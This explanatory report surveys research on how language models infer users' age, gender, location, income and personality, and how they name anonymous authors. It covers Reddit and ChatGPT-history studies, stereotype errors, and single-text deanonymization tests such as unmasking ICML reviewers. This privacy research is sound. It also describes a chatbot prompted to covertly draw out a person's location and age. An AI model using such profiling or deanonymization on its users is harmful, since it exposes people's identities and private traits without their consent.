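# What language models can infer about their users from writing style, timing, metadata and voice

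## What are incidental signals, and how is inference from them measured?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one word after another, what is likely to come next. Chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and the people who use them tell them a great deal on purpose. They also give away a good deal that they never set out to tell. Suppose that a chatbot receives this message at 11:40 on a Thursday night:

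> hiya, my mums boiler packed in again and the landlord wont answer. can u write him something firm but not rude? got my chem mock tmrw so needs to be quick

The writer states that the boiler has broken down again, that their mother has a landlord, and that there is a chemistry exam the next day; everything else has to be inferred. "Mum" and "packed in" point to Britain, as does "mock", the usual British word for a practice exam. Someone with a chemistry mock is probably between 15 and 18 and probably lives with their mother. The missing apostrophes and "tmrw" suggest that the writer was using a phone. The message contains very little evidence of the writer's sex. Any of these guesses could be wrong, since Irish pupils also sit mocks, and so do 30-year-olds retaking the exam.

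Information that a user states outright is a disclosure. Information that a user gives off without meaning to, such as spelling habits, hours of use or an accent, is an incidental signal. The same words can be both, as when the writer above disclosed an exam and thereby signalled an age. *Language Models Model Us* suggests that inference can depend very little on disclosure. In its experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, guessed people's gender from their dating profile essays and was right about 90% of the time. Accuracy was still 88% after the experimenters removed every profile with words that indicated the writer's gender.

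Attribute inference means guessing a trait of a person, such as age, gender, location or income, from data that does not state it. When the data is text, it is also known by an older name, author profiling. PAN's *Author Profiling 2013* (2013), the web page of a text analysis contest, describes profiling as the study of how classes of people share a language, as distinct from the style of one individual. Authorship attribution means naming the person who wrote a text, with or without a list of candidates. Profiling and attribution both draw on stylometry, the study of measurable habits in writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that attribution without a list is now possible with current models. Deanonymization means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a real person. Lermen, Swanson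 and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divide it into two steps, profiling the unknown person and then matching the profile to a known identity.

A model can use the boiler message to profile the person who wrote it, but can do hardly any matching with it. Millions of British teenagers have exams, and one who has published nothing has left no writing for a model to recognize. A school, a street or a reused username would quickly make matching easier.

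### Who receives which signals

What anyone can infer depends on what reaches them, and at least three observers stand in different positions.

| Observer | What it receives | What the boiler message yields |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The text, the sound if the user speaks to it, and whatever else the company puts in its context | The spelling, "mum", the chemistry mock |
| The company running the model | All of that, plus account, device, network and timing data | Also the sign-up details, the make of phone, the rough location and the late hour |
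| An eavesdropper on the network | Encrypted traffic | That a device sent something short to a chat service and got something longer back |

The company's extra material is metadata, meaning data about an interaction other than its content. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists many kinds. The account provides a name, date of birth and payment details. Use of the service provides the internet address, browser, time zone, country, dates and times of access, type of device and operating system. OpenAI works out a general location from the internet address. The policy also says that OpenAI uses data to estimate a user's age and offer "an age-appropriate experience", even though it asks for a date of birth.

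A model has access only to its context, the material it can draw on as it answers, and the company decides what goes into it. The company can pass on some of what it has recorded, such as the local time or notes from last month's chats. Unless it includes the time, the model can't use the late hour of the boiler message. The eavesdropper has access to neither the words nor the account, but can still get information from the size and timing of encrypted packets. A defense against one observer may not work against another. Encryption keeps the eavesdropper from reading the messages but doesn't change what the company can see, and signing up under a false name doesn't remove clues from the user's writing, such as the word "mum".

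### Why next-word prediction rewards guessing the author

Nobody has to teach a language model to profile people. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, and at each word they penalize it according to how little probability it gave to the word that actually came next. They attach no labels for age or nationality. But authors differ in what they write next, so a model with a good idea of who is writing will pay a smaller penalty. With *a* standing for a type of author, the best prediction is

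p(next word | text) = Σₐ p(next word | text, a) × p(a | text)

The first factor is how likely an author of type *a* is to use the word at this point. The second is how likely it is, given the text so far, that the author is of type *a*. The sum runs over all the types. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) gives the general form, an integral over a hidden "concept" that the sentences of a document share. The type of author is one thing those sentences have in common. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) also treats each document as the product of a hidden context, and separates the influence of that context on the next word from the short-range linguistic structure that documents share.

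Invented numbers show how the sum works. Let there be two types of author, British (20% of the training text) and American (80%). When they mention their mothers, 90% of the British authors write "mum" and 2.5% of the Americans do. Out of 1,000 authors, that makes 180 British and 20 American writers of "mum", so once the word has appeared, the probability that the author is British has risen from 0.2 to 0.9. Now the text continues "we rent a small", and the next word is "flat", which a British author would choose here with probability 0.6 and an American with probability 0.02. The formula gives

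p("flat" | text) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.542

A model that did not take "mum" into account would keep the original 20% probability that the writer is British and arrive at 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.136. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, so for this word it is about 0.9 bits for the model that takes "mum" into account and about 2.9 for the one that does not. The inference can also increase the penalty. If "apartment" has probability 0.05 for British writers and 0.5 for Americans, then when an American writes "mum" and later "apartment", the penalty for "apartment" is about 2.1 bits higher for the model that made the inference. But only one in ten people who write "mum" is American, so over millions of documents training favors that model.

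All this describes an ideal predictor, and a real network might use a cruder method. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this with a small network. He generated 10,000 documents, each containing ten statements by a single author. One type of author believed the statements in a set A, another believed those in a set B, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained the network on these documents without labeling the authors. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token (a token is the unit of text that a model processes) then identified the type of author with 98% accuracy on new documents. The state also influenced what the network wrote. When Andreas set it to the average for A-type documents, 89% of the output was A-type.

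Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. If training text comes from many different sources, a model that predicts it well must become less uncertain as it reads, because each word helps identify the source. They derive this from the training penalty alone, so it holds for any architecture, and they list the ability of AI models to "home in on their users" as one consequence. Their experiments used artificial sequences, and the proof covers text of the same kind as the training data, which a chat with an assistant only roughly matches. *Language Models Model Us* raises a related doubt, that the later training which turns a raw predictor into a chatbot may give "the user" a special role, so that inferences about users differ from those about authors in general. The theory therefore gives a good reason to expect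 the ability, but almost no indication of how accurate it is for traits such as age or income.

### Accuracy and what to compare it with

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of guesses that are correct. When there are many possible answers, as with cities, researchers often let the model give several guesses. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess, while top-3 accuracy counts a success if any of the first three is correct. If a model answers "London, Leeds, Manchester" for a writer in Leeds, that counts as a success under top-3 accuracy but not under top-1.

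An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, which is usually the score of a program that ignores the text and always gives the most common answer (the majority-class baseline). In *Language Models Model Us*, GPT-3.5-turbo reached 86% on gender in the main test, against a baseline of 50.4%. On sexual orientation it reached 67%, well below the baseline of 93%, which was high because nearly all the profiles belonged to straight people. A low score can also be well above the baseline. In PAN's 2013 contest, the best program got both age group and gender right for only 38.9% of the English-speaking authors, but with six possible combinations the baseline was 16.5%, and two of the 21 teams scored below it.

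For a rare trait, the right measures are precision and recall, not accuracy. Precision is the share of people flagged who have the trait, and recall is the share of people with the trait who are flagged. Suppose a company tests 10,000 users to find those under 18, and 500 of them (5%) are minors. The test catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, so it flags 450 minors and 475 adults. Recall is 90%, but precision is 450 out of 925, or about 49%, which means slightly more than half of the people the company treats as children are adults.

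The overall accuracy of this test is 94.75%. A program that called everybody an adult would score 95% and find no minors at all. The F1 score, which researchers often report in place of accuracy, guards against this by combining precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It comes to 0.63 for the test and to zero for the program.

The precision is low because the base rate, meaning how common the trait is among users, is low. On a homework app where half the users are minors, the same test would be right in about 95% of its flags. Where only 5% of users are minors, the company would have to cut its false flags from 5% of adults to about 0.5% for nine in ten flags to be correct. An accuracy figure from a balanced test set therefore does not carry over to a service with a different mix of users.

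The same arithmetic applies to deanonymization, often with much lower base rates. If few of the accounts under attack have any match among the candidates, then, as Lermen and colleagues point out, any guess is probably false from the outset. Attackers can protect their precision by abstaining when their confidence is low, but this lowers recall, so results in this field usually report the two together, such as recall at 99% precision. Summary scores that average over all levels of confidence can hide differences between models at strict thresholds. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, asked language models whether two podcast transcripts came from the same speaker. Two of the models had nearly identical summary scores, but at a threshold that wrongly linked only 1% of the pairs of different speakers, one found more than twice as many of the true pairs as the other.

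These measures are also limited because they score only the answers a model gives when asked. A right answer proves that the model can make the inference, but a wrong answer or a refusal doesn't prove that it can't, because a better question might have drawn the inference out. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, a proposal for reading such inferences from a model's internal activity, therefore treats results from prompting as a loose lower bound. That seems right for what a model can represent about an author, but it is no reason to assume that the model acts on that information.

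### Before language models

Researchers knew well before chatbots that harmless details can identify a person when combined. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from 1990 census figures that postcode, gender and date of birth together probably singled out 87% of the US population. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, there were 365,000 possible combinations of the three details for 54,805 voters. The 87% figure may be too high, since Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got 63% from the 2000 census. To name someone, an investigator must also find the same combination next to a name. When Sweeney tried this on about 579 volunteers in a DNA project who had given all three details, she could name 241 of them, or 42%, according to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013). Narayanan and Shmatikov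 (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that people's tastes can identify them too. Netflix had released the film ratings of some 480,000 subscribers without their names, and eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to pick out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Obscure films helped most, since few people had rated them. In a practical test on a few dozen users of the public film site IMDb, the pair found a strong match for only two, according to KDnuggets (2007). Attacks of this kind needed structured data or a patient investigator, and the profiling programs in the PAN contests learned their one task from labeled examples. Staab and colleagues (2024) then showed on 520 Reddit profiles that general-purpose language models could infer personal traits from ordinary posts.

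## How well can a model infer age, gender, location and other traits from text?

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users posted between 2012 and early 2016. They read each user's comments and noted whatever they could work out about eight traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for three guesses at each trait. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers have kept the study's method and list of traits.

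GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 85.5% of the traits right on its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It did best on sex (98%), place of birth (93%) and relationship status (92%), followed by location (86%) and age (78%, counting any guess within five years). It did worse on occupation (72%), education (68%) and income (63%). Larger models did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest scored 66%.

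### Clues of content and clues of style

Staab and colleagues kept the real comments private and published invented ones that closely resemble them. In one, a commuter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", which drivers make mainly in Melbourne. In another, someone remembers watching the 1969 moon landing while in first grade, which made them about 60 when the study came out. In a third, someone had to do "RS" after leaving a Swiss secondary school. RS is the army's basic training, which is compulsory only for men.

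All of these clues come from content, or what the person talks about. Others come from style, or how the person says it, which includes spelling, slang, sentence length and formality. The spelling "colour", for example, suggests a writer from outside the United States, whatever the sentence is about. Many comments contain both kinds of clue. One of the invented writers complains about busybodies at hawker centres (open-air food courts) in English full of "la" and "leh", and either the food courts or the slang would be enough to suggest Singapore.

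Content clues can be nearly conclusive, while style usually only makes a trait somewhat more or less likely. Deleting the obvious content clues doesn't reliably hide the trait. After a commercial tool blanked out every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still gave the right location about 55% of the time.

GPT-4's 85% accuracy applies only to traits that a careful person could also infer from the comments. With 520 users and eight traits, there were 4,160 possible facts, and the human readers felt able to label only 1,184 of them. The study scored the models on the 1,066 labels the readers were fairly sure of, about a quarter of the total, and gives no accuracy for the rest. The readers also rated about a quarter of their labels as very easy, and in some of these cases the writer came close to stating the trait outright. In one invented example at this level, the writer mentions having "a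 Masters degree in my pocket".

The labels could be wrong too, since no Reddit user confirmed them. A second person relabeled about a quarter of the data and agreed with the original labels on 222 of 246 traits. GPT-4's first guess was right for 92.7% of those 222, so some of its apparent mistakes were probably mistakes in the labels.

Staab and colleagues also tested gender inference without this selection. They gave GPT-4 100 tweets from each of 1,900 people in the 2018 PAN contest data, with about as many women as men. GPT-4 identified gender correctly for 90.2% of them. The best program in the contest, trained specifically for the task, had reached 82.2% on a similar set.

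### What complete ChatGPT histories give away

Unlike Reddit comments, chatbot conversations are private, and over months they can come to cover a user's work, health and family. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, paid people in four countries to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and to state their age, gender and country. The final group had 1,057 users: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan.

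Zaman and Garimella tested what a model can infer about users after removing the messages in which they described themselves. To find those messages, they had Llama 3.3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), check every message for self-descriptions such as "I am 25", "as a mother" or "as an Indian". The same model then read the remaining messages and guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket, giving a short explanation before each answer. Using one model for both tasks makes it less likely that the guesses rely on self-descriptions that a weaker filter would have missed.

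The language model's guesses had a weighted F1 (the average of each group's F1 score, weighted by group size) of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The majority baselines were 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. A conventional program trained on word counts, topics and measures of style reached 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48. The language model was therefore much better than the conventional program at inferring country, but hardly better at inferring age.

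The results look more modest when measured by plain accuracy. The model got gender right for 76% of users, but always answering "man" would have been right for 66%. It got age bracket right for 52%, compared with 40% for always answering "25–34". Country was still the strongest result, at 81%, compared with 43% for always answering "India".

#### Does language or a stray place name explain the country result?

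Brazil is an easy country to identify because most people who write to ChatGPT in Portuguese live there, and presumably everyone in this group who wrote in Portuguese did too. But excluding Brazilians leaves the overall accuracy at 81%, with the model right about 690 of the remaining 852 users. Zaman and Garimella call Portuguese an anchor that other clues can't override, but it was less reliable than they suggest. Accuracy for Brazilians fell from 94% after a quarter of their messages to 81% after all of them.

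Place names are a more serious concern, because the filter's written instructions cover age, gender, family role, religion and ethnic or national background, but not places. About 11% of the messages it flagged did concern location, so it removed some of this information, but a question about bus times in Lahore could easily have passed. The paper is inconsistent about a second tool, which detects names of people, places and organizations. The introduction describes it as removing these names before the test, but the methods section describes it as only counting them for a separate analysis. Either way, the tool worked only on English messages. The result therefore shows that a user's country is still easy to infer after self-descriptions are deleted, but not that the model inferred it from style. It could have used other clues, such as prices in rupees or the name of a local bank.

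#### How much text it takes

According to Zaman and Garimella, most of the signal for gender and country is in the first 5% of a donor's history, or a few dozen messages on average. The gender results fit this well, with accuracy of 73% at that point and 76% at the end. Country accuracy rose from 59% to 81%, so later messages still helped a good deal. Age took the longest to infer. When the model settled on the correct age bracket, it typically needed 70% of the history to do so.

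Zaman and Garimella got all of these figures from a compressed version of a model that was already old when their paper appeared in 2026. When they tested four open-weight models on 100 users, accuracy in inferring country rose from 68% with the smallest model to 83% with the largest, Llama 3.3, and accuracy for gender and age also rose. Current models would probably do better on the same histories, unless they refused to guess.

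### Women, older people and fluent speakers of English

The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It did not correctly classify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It correctly identified the country of 95% of the Indians, but only 75% of the Nigerians and 53% of the Pakistanis. For 124 users, it named a country outside the four, usually the United States (98 users) or the United Kingdom (15). The published precision figures imply that it also misclassified about 60 people from the other three countries as Indian.

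Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found four recurring stereotypes. The model treated technical subjects such as Linux or finance as male, technical skill as Western, fluent English as American and contemporary interests as young. For example, it placed people over 45 who talked about 3D modeling software in a younger age bracket, citing the software in its explanations.

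A model that always guessed the most likely trait, as in the "mum" example, would make many of these mistakes. If more men than women write about Linux online, "man" is the better guess for an unknown person who asks about Linux, but it is wrong for every woman who does. Guessing that someone who writes fluent English is American may also have been reasonable for the model's training text, but it is a poor guess for ChatGPT users in Lagos or Karachi, where the base rates are different.

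The model therefore keeps misclassifying the same people, and more text helps only a little. It correctly identified 46% of the women after a quarter of their messages and 50% after all of them. These errors might give a woman who works in software some privacy, but a service that adapts to its guesses will keep treating her as somebody else.

### A seventeen-year-old who wrote like an adult

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested this kind of error on newer models. She used three short handwritten answers to an extra-credit question on a community college biology exam. The question asked students what happiness is and whether they were happy. A 17-year-old man wrote the most formal answer, which calls happiness a concept with many interpretations and ends with him unsure whether he is happy. A 28-year-old woman wrote about feeling at home and having a full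 belly. A 45-year-old man wrote the most casual answer, about season tickets for ice hockey.

In July 2026 Lee gave six models the three answers and the writers' ages and genders, and asked them to match each answer to its writer. Random matching would get a third right on average.

| Model | Assignments right | Average stated confidence | Teenager's answer given to an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% |
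| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4o (from 2024) | 25% | 86% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% |

The weaker models mostly gave the 28-year-old woman the teenager's answer. Lee thinks they mistook register (how formally someone writes) for age. The strongest model mostly avoided this mistake, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, so the error is not inherent to language models.

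Even the good scores depended on giving the models a list of ages. When Lee left out the list and asked for an open guess at the teenager's age, Claude Fable 5 came within three years only 26% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 33%. Grok, GPT-4o and DeepSeek never did. Picking from four age brackets differs from naming an age in the same way.

Small changes to the request also affected the results. Claude Fable 5 fell from 94% to 69% when Lee added that the answers came from a community-college biology final. This should have made little difference, since the model already had the information that one of the writers was 17. A reminder that people adapt their writing to their readers raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 63% to 84%, but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

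#### Confidence and explanations

Abstaining on doubtful guesses protects an attacker's precision only if the model is more confident when it is right. In Lee's test, only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the difference was slight. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong, and the other two models showed no detectable connection between confidence and accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model to abstain to any extent, in 15 sessions, and in some of these it wrote that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample.

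After most sessions, Lee told the model the right answers and asked it to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, though it had also been the least accurate and the most confident. Each session started afresh, so the model could not learn from its explanations, but a model can evidently explain its errors fluently without having good judgment.

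The finding is also relevant to the four stereotypes in the ChatGPT histories, because Zaman and Garimella identified them from the model's explanations of its guesses, which may not describe what produced those guesses. The pattern of errors, in which the model missed half the women and all the older users, doesn't depend on the explanations.

Lee used three texts on one topic, a set designed to run against stereotype. Guessing the most likely traits is bound to fail on such a set, so the scores don't give an error rate for ordinary writing. No human readers took the test, and they might have done no better. The signed originals have since been lost, so nobody can now check the recorded ages. The overconfidence is harder to excuse than the wrong guesses, because a model that guesses the most likely traits should still report confidence that matches how often it is right.

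### Education, occupation and income

Staab and colleagues did not release the Reddit profiles they used, so many later tests use invented people, usually from SynthPAI. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) introduced this dataset of more than 7,800 Reddit-style comments, which language models wrote while playing characters with assigned traits.

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used SynthPAI to compare three ways of profiling a person with GPT-4o. The first, from Staab and colleagues, puts a person's whole history into a single prompt. The second, AutoProfiler, is a team of cooperating agents from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), where it extracted an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user. The third, their own GraphProfiler, reads each post separately, records people, places, jobs and habits and the links between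 them in a graph, then searches the graph for evidence about one trait at a time. Each entry in the graph links to its source post, so a user can see which posts revealed a trait.

All three methods correctly inferred 86% to 89% of the traits. Accuracy was, for example, 93% for occupation, 85% for education and 64% for income. Income was also GPT-4's worst trait on the real Reddit profiles, but occupation and education were much harder to infer there. Invented people probably leave clearer clues, since a model told to play a nurse will tend to bring up nursing. Khan and colleagues also scored fairly generously, accepting an age range that contained the right age or a location that was right but less precise.

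The ChatGPT donors included 212 Indians who had also stated their education, income, religion and vote. Llama 3.3 inferred these traits from their chats with F1 scores of 0.78 for education, 0.71 for religion, 0.56 for income and 0.52 for voting preference. Zaman and Garimella give no majority baselines, so the education score could be high partly because most of the group had similar schooling. The model did better on income when it used Google searches (0.62), but its errors show why income is hard to infer. Well-off people mostly searched for ordinary things, and the model put them in a middle income band. Students looked up expensive goods and business ideas, and the model took them for high earners.

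Khan and colleagues also tested their program on 208 real Reddit users with an average of 450 comments each, after removing comments in which users directly disclosed the traits being inferred. The program got 81% of the ages and 88.5% of the sexes right. The simpler single-prompt method did better, with 92% for the two traits together, but it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for it.

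The posts that GraphProfiler cited as evidence typically made up only about 3% of a person's history, or roughly a dozen comments out of 450. From those posts alone, GPT-4o inferred the trait 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. This suggests that the inferences rest largely on content rather than on a style that runs through everything a person writes. The cited posts did not hold all the evidence, though, since GraphProfiler was right 85% of the time with the whole history.

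### When there is only one conversation

Long histories make all of this easier. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model of 2026, to infer seven traits of a user from a single conversation. The conversations came from a public collection of 8,011, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries had talked to chatbots and stated their own traits. The model beat the majority baseline (always choosing the most common group) on only two traits, gender and proficiency in English. On education it did no better than picking at random. It leaned towards the most common groups, answering "male", "18–34" and "native speaker" too often.

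The next table compares these results with those from the two studies of longer texts. Each figure is the share of guesses that were correct, with the majority baseline in brackets where the published numbers allow it.

| Trait | Reddit comments, GPT-4 | Full ChatGPT history, Llama 3.3 | One conversation, Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 98% | 76% (66%) | 59% (50%) |
| Age | 78% | 52% (40%) | 51% (53%) |
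| Location or country | 86% | 81% (43%) | not tested |
| Relationship status | 92% | not tested | 58% (59%) |
| Education | 68% | see above | 33% (60%) |

The studies use different categories, so only large differences between the columns are meaningful. The Reddit column is high partly because it leaves out every trait that the human readers couldn't find. The other two columns include everybody, even people who had only asked for help with a spreadsheet. The middle column is more like the situation of someone who has used a chatbot for a year, and the last column is more like that of a new user.

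Kimi might have done better with step-by-step reasoning, which Neplenbroek and colleagues had switched off to save computation. They also tested whether the internal states of two smaller models contained more information about the traits than the models' answers did. Simple classifiers trained on these states usually beat the baselines in some of the later layers, but their scores were low. So at least these two models did not contain much hidden information about the user after one conversation.

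### Personality

Psychologists usually describe personality by the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. They measure these traits with questionnaires, so a study can compare a model's guesses with people's own answers. Studies usually measure the agreement by the correlation *r*, which is 0 if the guesses are useless and 1 if they rise and fall exactly with the questionnaire scores. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in those scores that the guesses account for.

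By this measure, models without special training do badly at inferring personality. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models transcripts of interviews in which about 520 American adults talked about recent events in their lives. The best result for any of the five personality traits was an *r* of 0.25, for conscientiousness, which accounts for about 6% of the differences between people. However, the guesses were very stable, and one model gave almost the same scores each of the three times it was asked about the same person. A company that tested such a system only for consistency would wrongly conclude that it worked.

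Training a model for the task helps to some extent. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained RoBERTa, a small and older language model, to sort the users into three levels on each trait. It did better than chance in several cases but not in all. Its accuracy on extraversion was 44% above the baseline when it read chats about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline was one in three, it was correct about 48% of the time. Desmarais (2026), in the Euronews report *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, gives the highest accuracy for any trait as 61%. Desmarais also reports that the classifier did best on agreeableness and emotional stability and did poorly on conscientiousness, the one trait for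 which Zhu and colleagues had found any real signal. These results conflict, so we don't yet know which personality traits show most clearly in text.

Personality also appears harder to infer than demographic traits when researchers use the same method for both. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on over a million Reddit comments. The F1 score rose above the baseline by about 0.25 for gender and for living in the United States, by 0.24 for being under 25, and by 0.20 to 0.23 for four personality types. The gap is small, and they tested only combinations of trait and forum that had looked promising in earlier runs. The subject of conversation also mattered. Introverts were hard to identify in a forum for teenagers, where posts are short and jokey, and easier to identify in political forums, where people argue at length.

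A chatbot can draw out personal information by asking questions. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had people talk to a GPT-4 chatbot. It inferred their personalities best when its instructions told it to draw out relevant information, with an average *r* of 0.44. That accounts for about a fifth of the differences between people, roughly three times as much as the best result from the interview transcripts. Staab and colleagues ran a similar test with demographic traits but, for ethical reasons, used no real people. One copy of GPT-4 chatted pleasantly while trying to find out its partner's location, age and sex, and another copy played the partner with instructions to reveal none of them. Over 224 rounds, the first copy guessed right 59% of the time.

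## Can a model name the author of a text it has never seen?

The first reports that language models could name a writer, rather than just guess their traits, came from people who tested the models on their own writing. In 2024 the essayist Gwern Branwen pasted one of his new comments into GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to chat. He added a date and the word "Author:", and the model completed the line with his name. But people had already noticed that GPT-4-base mentioned Gwern in almost any discussion of language models. A model that does this will often be right when Gwern tests it on his usual subject, even if it can't distinguish his prose from anyone else's.

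Kelsey Piper, a journalist, ran a more careful test in April 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. As she reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she gave the model 125 words from an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television comedy, and it named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers. Because the chat app might have passed her account details to the model, Piper had turned memory off and used incognito mode. Claude named her again when a friend ran the test on his own computer and when she ran it through the API, which lets programs query a model without the chat app.

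A political column rules out many possible authors, so Piper also tried genres in which she had never published. Claude named her from a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. ChatGPT also named her from the review and the essay. The essay described competitive debating, which may have been a clue.

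### Replications and failures

Other writers soon tried the same thing. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who gave Opus 4.7 shorter and shorter pieces of unpublished work to find out how few words it needed to identify her. It needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she began almost 20 years ago, 1,132 words of a newer science fiction novel, and only 124 words of her eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed some of the more specific details. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that a model also identified the writer Tom Chivers. This is much weaker evidence, because the passage he used came from a book he published in 2019, which the model could have memorized.

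In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet. He gave Opus 4.7 a description of a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move that he had written the day before, and it reliably named him, though he had hardly ever mentioned the sport online. His prompt was leading because he told the model that it had identified him many times before from his published writing, which implied that it could recognize the writer. The prompt without the jiu-jitsu text did not produce his name, so the text must have contributed something.

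Piper tested passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and Claude identified none of them. When she gave it a friend's messages from a private Discord channel, it guessed two other members, including Piper. It also attributed a second friend's writing to a third friend. Piper thinks people pick up habits of style from their circle. If so, a wrong guess can still point to the right group while casting suspicion on an innocent person.

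Readers of her article proposed some more mundane explanations. One suggested that Piper is known for asking AI models to guess authors, so her name is a good guess whenever someone tries this test. Another reader at first got Alexander and Yglesias instead of Piper, then realized that both were on a list of favorite writers in the reader's saved preferences. After deleting the list, the reader got Piper every time.

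Such stories can't show how often the method works, since people are more likely to publish successes than failures. One person who tried eight texts had four successes, and thought they came from the subject matter. *Truesight*, a benchmark proposal named after the slang term for this ability, criticizes the evidence as mostly anecdotal. It proposes that a fair test control for texts that state the answer, revealing names, distinctive formatting and memorized passages.

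### One text and no list of suspects

Desai and colleagues published a much larger test in December 2026, with 18,677 texts of six kinds. Each model received a single text, with no web search, no other writing samples and no list of candidates. It had to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, name one author even if unsure, and state its confidence. The team queried the models through APIs because, in an early run, the programming tool Claude Code had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written.

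The study used two kinds of material to rule out memorized answers. The first was private and included 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their writers' names ever became public. Co-author Hal Daumé III had access to them as the conference's former program co-chair, and he alone ran this part of the study. Six other researchers contributed 398 of their own reviews for various conferences.

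The second kind consisted of journal reviews, Reddit comments, research papers and stories that appeared online after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, so Opus 5.5 can't have seen them. This is slightly less certain for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after the collection ended. Its knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but developers sometimes use newer text in the later stages of training. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the private reviews.

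The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person. For papers, any of the co-authors counted.

| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% | 5% |
| Contributed reviews (398) | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 3% |
| Research papers (120) | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% | 8% |
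| Stories (206) | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% | 2% |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Public journal reviews (1,559) | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% | 6% |

The baseline for these scores is close to zero. The average ICML reviewer wrote four or five of the 15,136 reviews, so a program that always gave the same name would be right far less than 1% of the time.

Someone trying to unmask an ICML reviewer would also have more information than the models did, because the conference published a list of its reviewers. When Desai and colleagues added the list's 3,672 names to the prompt, Fable 5.2's accuracy on a subset of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. Fable 5.2 therefore named the right person for about nine in ten of the reviews by people on the list.

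The models scored low on public journal reviews because many of the reviews appear to be AI-generated. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 770 of the 1,559 reviews, and the models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those. Fable 5.2 scored 39% on the remaining reviews and 78% on reviews from the Nature family of journals, which tend to use prominent experts.

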